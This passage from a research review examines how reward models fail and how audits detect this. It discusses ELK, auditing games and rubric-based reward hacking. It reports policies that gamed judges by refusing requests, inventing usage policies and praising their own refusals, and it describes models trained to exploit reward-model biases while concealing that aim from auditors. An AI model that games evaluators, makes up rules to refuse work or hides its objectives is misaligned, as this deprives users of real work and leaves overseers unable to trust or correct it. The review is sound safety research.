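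A second theorem shows that the evaluation can always identify the outcome if it also includes responses from the policies trained on the original and the corrected reward, and measures their true reward and every spurious feature on the list. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since those quantities define the outcomes. The theorem is useful in practice because it specifies what researchers need to measure.

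Few studies have measured whether an unwanted computation can be removed. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published repairs and found none with enough evidence to show that the repair had worked. In five, the true reward fell in at least one setting. Another twelve reported better results from actual policies but did not report how other features changed. The remaining thirteen did not measure the policy's true reward. None of the 30 measured the trained policy's confidence, although reward models commonly penalise hedging and shorter answers leave less room for it.

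They also retested two published corrections for length by having each corrected reward model select the best of many responses. One had almost eliminated the correlation between reward and length across all prompts, reducing its average size from 0.32 to 0.04. But selection compares responses to the same prompt, and in that comparison all four of the newer reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction. Three of them did so more strongly than they had favoured either shorter or longer answers before. The other correction, Fein and colleagues' projection, improved results for four of the five reward models but not for the fifth, so Lamparth and Fein, who worked on both papers, count their own method among the five with a fall in results.

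### What a convincing repair would report

A convincing report on a repair would compare policies, trained from the same starting model on the original and the repaired reward. Where training is too expensive, selecting the best of many responses is a cheaper substitute. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using at least two starting models from different families, since the outcome can depend on the starting model alone. The report would then need to include:

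- a measure of what the developer actually wants, such as accuracy on open-ended questions, and not only the feature that the repair targets
- the change in other features that the policy might exploit, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy
- the overall scale of the rewards before and after, because a repair that shrinks every score may look safer only because the policy has learned less
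- results for cases where the feature goes with a better answer, such as the easy part of RM-Bench, to reveal overcorrection

Liu and colleagues come fairly close to this standard. They trained two policies and measured quality, length and sycophancy. They did not measure factual accuracy or confidence, where the length penalty failed. Even a complete report would rule out substitution only among the features it measured.

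## How far can a reward model be trusted when nobody can check the objective?

People found almost every known error in a reward model by comparing the model with something more reliable, such as a game's code, a correct answer or a better judge. For the hardest tasks, such as judging whether a long research plan will work, there may be nothing more reliable. Failing to find an error in a reward model for such a task is therefore only weak evidence that it has none.

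Known errors in reward models were found by checking the models against something more reliable, if ordinary human judgement counts. Michaud and colleagues knew how the gridworld computed its reward, and Tien and colleagues knew the true rewards for their robots. Anyone could tell that ChatGPT mentioned goblins too often, even without a formula for the right frequency. The exception is comparing reward models with each other, which needs no reference. Eisenstein and colleagues did this and found that equally accurate models often picked different summaries, but they couldn't tell from the comparison which model was wrong.

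Whether a task has a reference is a matter of degree. Doctors can grade medical answers, for example, but they are slow and sometimes disagree. Checking may also get less reliable as tasks get harder. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that judged answers without a reference. It wrongly rejected 0.6% of correct answers on the easiest quarter of the problems and 49% on the hardest quarter. The share of wrong answers it caught fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing them got stronger.

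How much a clean audit should reassure a developer depends on how likely the audit was to find an error. If $p$ is the probability of a serious error before the audit, and $d$ is the chance that the audit would find it, the probability after a clean result is

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}.$$

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a reward model has a serious error. If an audit that catches 90% of such errors finds nothing, that chance falls to 9%. If the audit catches only 20% of them, it falls only to 44%. Without a known objective to check the reward model against, developers usually don't know what share of serious errors their audit catches.

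### When the judge shares the error

The automated search by Wang and colleagues has a similar limit, because it reports only preferences that its judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, doesn't share. It caught the reward for invented details because the judge usually rejected them. If the judge had favored them too, the two models would have appeared to agree on what makes a good answer.

Wang and colleagues expect the choice of judge to matter little, provided the judge is capable and broadly shares human values, because the biases they found are clearly undesirable to people. This is a good reason to trust the biases on their list, but it isn't evidence about any the list leaves out. Their test with planted biases doesn't provide that evidence either, because it gave the reward model and the judge opposite preferences by design. They also point out that the method can compare any two models, even if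 neither is better, and it is probably safest to read its results as that kind of comparison.

Language models share a lot of errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference was the majority answer of 100 people. If $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, $k$ judges are worth about

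$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent ones. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth $9 / (1 + 8 \times 0.391) \approx 2.2$. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 2.6. On 51 of the 1,000 items all nine were wrong, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time instead of the expected 99.99%.

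People disagreed about many of these items, so some of the shared errors may be defensible answers. But the panel was also worth only about two independent votes on RewardBench, where the task is to pick the better of two responses.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) show what a shared error can do in training. They treated a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard, trained smaller judges to imitate its scores, and then trained policies on the smaller judges. When the judges scored without reasoning first, the policies' rewards rose but their gold-standard scores eventually fell. Policies trained on reasoning judges scored highly with both the judges and the gold standard, which looks like success.

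The outputs were a trick. The policy refused the request, made up a usage policy that the request supposedly violated, and added an assessment praising its own refusal. This worked on the gold standard even though the researchers had added a rule against such manipulation to its instructions. It also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for a public benchmark, where a policy with only 8 billion parameters beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time in creative writing. The researchers discovered the trick by reading the outputs, which was enough because anyone can see that a refusal is not a story. Reading would help much less if the output were a plan that nobody could evaluate.

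### Reporting the truth or predicting the evaluator

People can share an error with the reward model too, because they supply its labels. The best-known analysis of this problem, the Alignment Research Center's *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), describes a hypothetical AI system that operates a vault to protect a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out actions whose videos look good.

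Some action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might let a thief take the diamond while the camera shows a picture of it. To predict that video correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations. To get at this information, the developers add a second output, the reporter, which answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on simple cases, where people are confident of the answer.

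Training could produce either of two reporters. The direct translator translates what the predictor has inferred about the vault into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after seeing the actions and the video.

| Situation | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Can people label it correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Yes | Yes | Yes |
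| A thief takes the diamond in plain view | No | No | Yes |
| A thief clumsily covers the camera and takes it | No | No | Yes |
| A thief takes it after undetectable tampering | No | Yes | No |

The translator and the simulator agree on every case that a person can check, because what the person believes in those cases is true. They therefore have the same training loss and held-out accuracy. If people sometimes make mistakes, the simulator matches their labels better. With 10 wrong labels in 10,000, a perfect translator disagrees with those 10 and a perfect simulator disagrees with none.

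The brake-light reward had a similar ambiguity, but someone could resolve it by filming a car with a broken bulb and labelling the result. Here, the cases that would resolve the ambiguity are the ones people label wrongly. Extra cameras would let people check some of these cases, and Christiano, Cotra and Xu think it sensible to install many independent sensors. They don't want to rely on this, because a more capable system might find plans that fool every sensor.

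An ordinary reward model has no separate predictor, but it raises the same question, because a model trained on human ratings may learn either what makes an answer good or what makes people think it is good. The simulated robot hand that appeared to grasp an object is a mild example, because people could discover the mistake by looking from another angle.

None of this proves that training will produce the human simulator. Christiano, Cotra and Xu look for any plausible situation in which a training method would fail, without estimating how likely it is. They say it isn't obvious which reporter would result from training. They also see a reason for hope, because the predictor has already inferred what is happening, so translating those inferences may be the most natural way to answer.

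Developers could try to favor the translator, for example by rewarding reporters whose answers change with the predictor's internal state, since a human simulator might ignore most of that state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. The reporter could use the predictor's state to generate random numbers that pick one of the situations a person would consider possible. Its answers would then vary with the state without being any more honest.

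In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) report somewhat encouraging results from telling a language model how reliable its evaluator was. The model had to decide whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, while agreeing with it earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on how suggestible the evaluator was. When the test prompt described a strict evaluator of a kind that had never appeared in training, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% after training without descriptions of the evaluator.

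The improvement occurred in six of nine training runs. The task was also easier than the vault. Honesty earned more whenever agreement with a wrong answer earned less than 1 point, so the training data already contained examples of the behavior a strict evaluator would reward. The developers also knew exactly how the evaluator erred.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) trains models without any external labels. This method matched training on correct labels for GSM8K and TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, and beat training on human preference labels for Alpaca, a set of general instructions. A pretrained model may therefore be capable of better judgements than human labels can teach it. But the comparison with correct labels was possible only because those labels already existed.

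### Are objectives easier to inspect than policies?

Michaud and colleagues are more optimistic about inspecting the reward model itself. They borrow an example from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict the turns, but you can predict that you will arrive. The goal is simpler than the means of achieving it. They expect human objectives to stay about as complex while policies become much more complicated, so the advantage of inspecting rewards should grow.

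This is a good reason to examine the reward as well as the policy, and developers can start before they have trained a policy. Auditing the reward is difficult because auditors have to inspect a network rather than the objective itself. The gridworld's true reward can be stated in one sentence, but no simple formula exactly matched the learned reward. Jenner and Gleave also found noise in learned rewards that harmless shaping could not explain. For a task such as judging a proof, a reward model may need nearly as much knowledge as the policy to judge properly.

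Simplicity also doesn't distinguish between the two reporters. "Keep the diamond safe" and "make people believe that the diamond is safe" are both short objectives, so an auditor would need to understand the network well enough to tell which one it computes. Michaud and colleagues warn that their methods could give a false sense of security.

### Scoring auditors with planted errors

When one team plants an error and another looks for it, the first team can check the second's findings against what it planted. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes an exercise of this kind that Anthropic ran in 2025. The teams audited a policy, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that the researchers had trained to do whatever it predicted reward models would score highly.

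The researchers made up 52 reward-model biases, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate and penalising advice to see a doctor. They trained a language model on synthetic articles and company memos that described these biases as real, and then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of them. It also began to exploit the other five, although no training example had shown it doing so, and it exploited new biases described in a prompt. This suggests it had learned a general aim of exploiting reward-model biases, beyond the 47 it was rewarded for. The researchers also trained it to conceal this aim.

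Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. To succeed, a team had to trace the model's odd behaviour to its beliefs about reward models and identify more than 90% of the biases.

| Team | Access | Route to the answer | Researcher-hours | Succeeded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | A sparse-autoencoder feature that led to the synthetic articles | 1.5 | Yes |
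| 2 | Weights and training data | Odd behaviours, then a similar feature | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Hints from the model, then searches of the data | 10 | Yes |
| 4 | Conversation only | None | More than 70 | No |

Team 3 got its hints by writing the start of the model's reply as private notes about what not to mention, then letting the model continue. Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the biases, although the task was possible without the data. When asked directly about the fictional study behind the articles, the model could list all 52 biases.

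The exercise shows that auditors can find a hidden aim before they see it do any harm. It is weaker evidence of how well their tools work. The researchers later found that an ordinary search of the training data for text similar in meaning to Team 1's own prompt would have returned one of the synthetic articles as its 20th result. Only about 1 in 10,000 documents in the main corpus was synthetic, but those documents contained the answer explicitly. The training data wouldn't contain a description of an accidental error, such as a reward model confusing size with colour, so the same searches would probably be much worse at finding one.

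Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B and released it in December 2025 (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). It too exploited biases that the researchers had held out of training. After training to resist questioning, it almost never revealed its aim. Having the original model complete a text about the assistant had exposed its aim in 11.4% of attempts, but this essentially didn't work on the replica after that training.

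One sparse-autoencoder feature was active where the model exploited several biases, for example by adding a country's population or recommending a film, and also on the synthetic documents. But the same feature is active on chemistry and other technical text in the original Llama model, so an auditor might easily have overlooked it. The researchers didn't run an auditing game, so they don't know whether the feature would have helped.

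Testing an audit of a reward requires planting known errors in the reward. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this by adding known biases to a language-model judge and training policies on its scores. Gupta and Joshi report that policies learned to exploit six of the eight biases, after between 68 and 478 training steps. An auditing agent with no information about the judge flagged all six affected runs. This is a good result, but it measures detection after a policy has started to exploit the error, and biases that researchers think to plant may be easier to spot than ones they haven't thought of.

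### Checkable outcomes

Developers can avoid much of the problem by rewarding outcomes that a program can check. Gupta and Joshi report that in mathematics, rule-based answer checkers are right at least 99% of the time when they accept an answer. The checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected form. On average, they reject 7% to 14% of correct answers in mathematics and 42% to 65% in general science.

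Wrongly rejecting answers does much less harm than wrongly accepting answers that a policy can learn to produce. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cover, a model's accuracy on a maths benchmark rose from 5% to 72% even though the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed. With all the rewards correct, it reached 76%. In another study, a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python" reduced accuracy from 86% to 0.6%. It is therefore often better to replace a learned judge with a strict rule, even if the rule makes more mistakes.

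But a program checks only what it was written to check. For 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, an automated attacker in one audit found an incorrect program that passed the tests. The proof checker Lean guarantees that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to make sure that the statement expresses the intended problem. If a model writes the tests or translates the problem, the check depends on learned judgement again. In the same audit, 61.9% of repair tests written by language models were defective.

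Reliable checks can help a lot even when they are limited. In one study, models trained on the majority answer among their own attempts, and requiring a Lean proof of that answer gave almost the same results as training on the correct answers. In another, correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented training from collapsing, but only when the researchers chose which problems to label instead of picking them at random.

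### Written rubrics

For medical advice or essays, developers often write a rubric for each question and have a language model decide which criteria a response meets. A person can read the criteria, so the objective is much easier to inspect than a single learned score. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two ways this approach can still go wrong.

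The model that grades responses against the rubric can make mistakes. Researchers trained policies with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, gpt-oss-120b. At regular intervals, three frontier models checked the criteria that the grader had newly marked as satisfied. In medicine, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% under the weak grader but stayed between 15% and 21% under the strong one. One typical mistake was accepting a response that met only half of a two-part criterion.

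The rubric can also leave out part of what makes an answer good. The three frontier models compared the policy before and after training with the strong medical grader. They preferred the trained version on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness had improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could mislead, so the rubrics mostly rewarded the presence of content.

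A better grader reduces the first kind of error but can't add a criterion that the rubric lacks. The researchers noticed the gap by asking language models for an overall judgement, the kind of judgement the rubric was supposed to replace. Their frontier models agreed with human experts about as much as the experts agreed with each other, but the researchers can't rule out errors that all the models share.

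### What good test results support

High held-out accuracy shows that a reward model predicts its evaluators' judgements on responses similar to those in the data. This is useful evidence about quality if the evaluators can tell good responses from bad ones, but otherwise a model that only simulates the evaluators would score just as well as one that judges quality. Poor accuracy is more informative, since it can rule a model out. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, judges with 81% accuracy or less left a policy worse than it started, while those with 92% or more improved it.

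Once reward models reach some level of accuracy, accuracy may not help to choose between them. The reasoning and non-reasoning judges that Liu, Yu and colleagues trained agreed with the gold standard about equally well on a fixed test, but produced very different policies. A designer should therefore also test the reward model on the trained policy's own outputs, with the best available evaluators, because no fixed test set can show how a policy will respond to the reward.

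If auditors with the same tools and access have found 18 of 20 planted errors, a clean audit is good evidence against similar errors, but much weaker evidence against errors that the judge shares or that nobody thought to plant. If the auditors have never been tested this way, the designer has no good estimate of $d$, and a clean result may mean only that the audit was poor.

Agreement among several reward models can rule out accidents of a single training run, but not errors that the models share, as in the example of the red and blue boxes. Agreement is stronger evidence when the reward models were trained from different base models and their evaluators had different information, for example if one group saw only the final report and another could rerun the experiment. Designers can use disagreement to choose which cases an expert should review.
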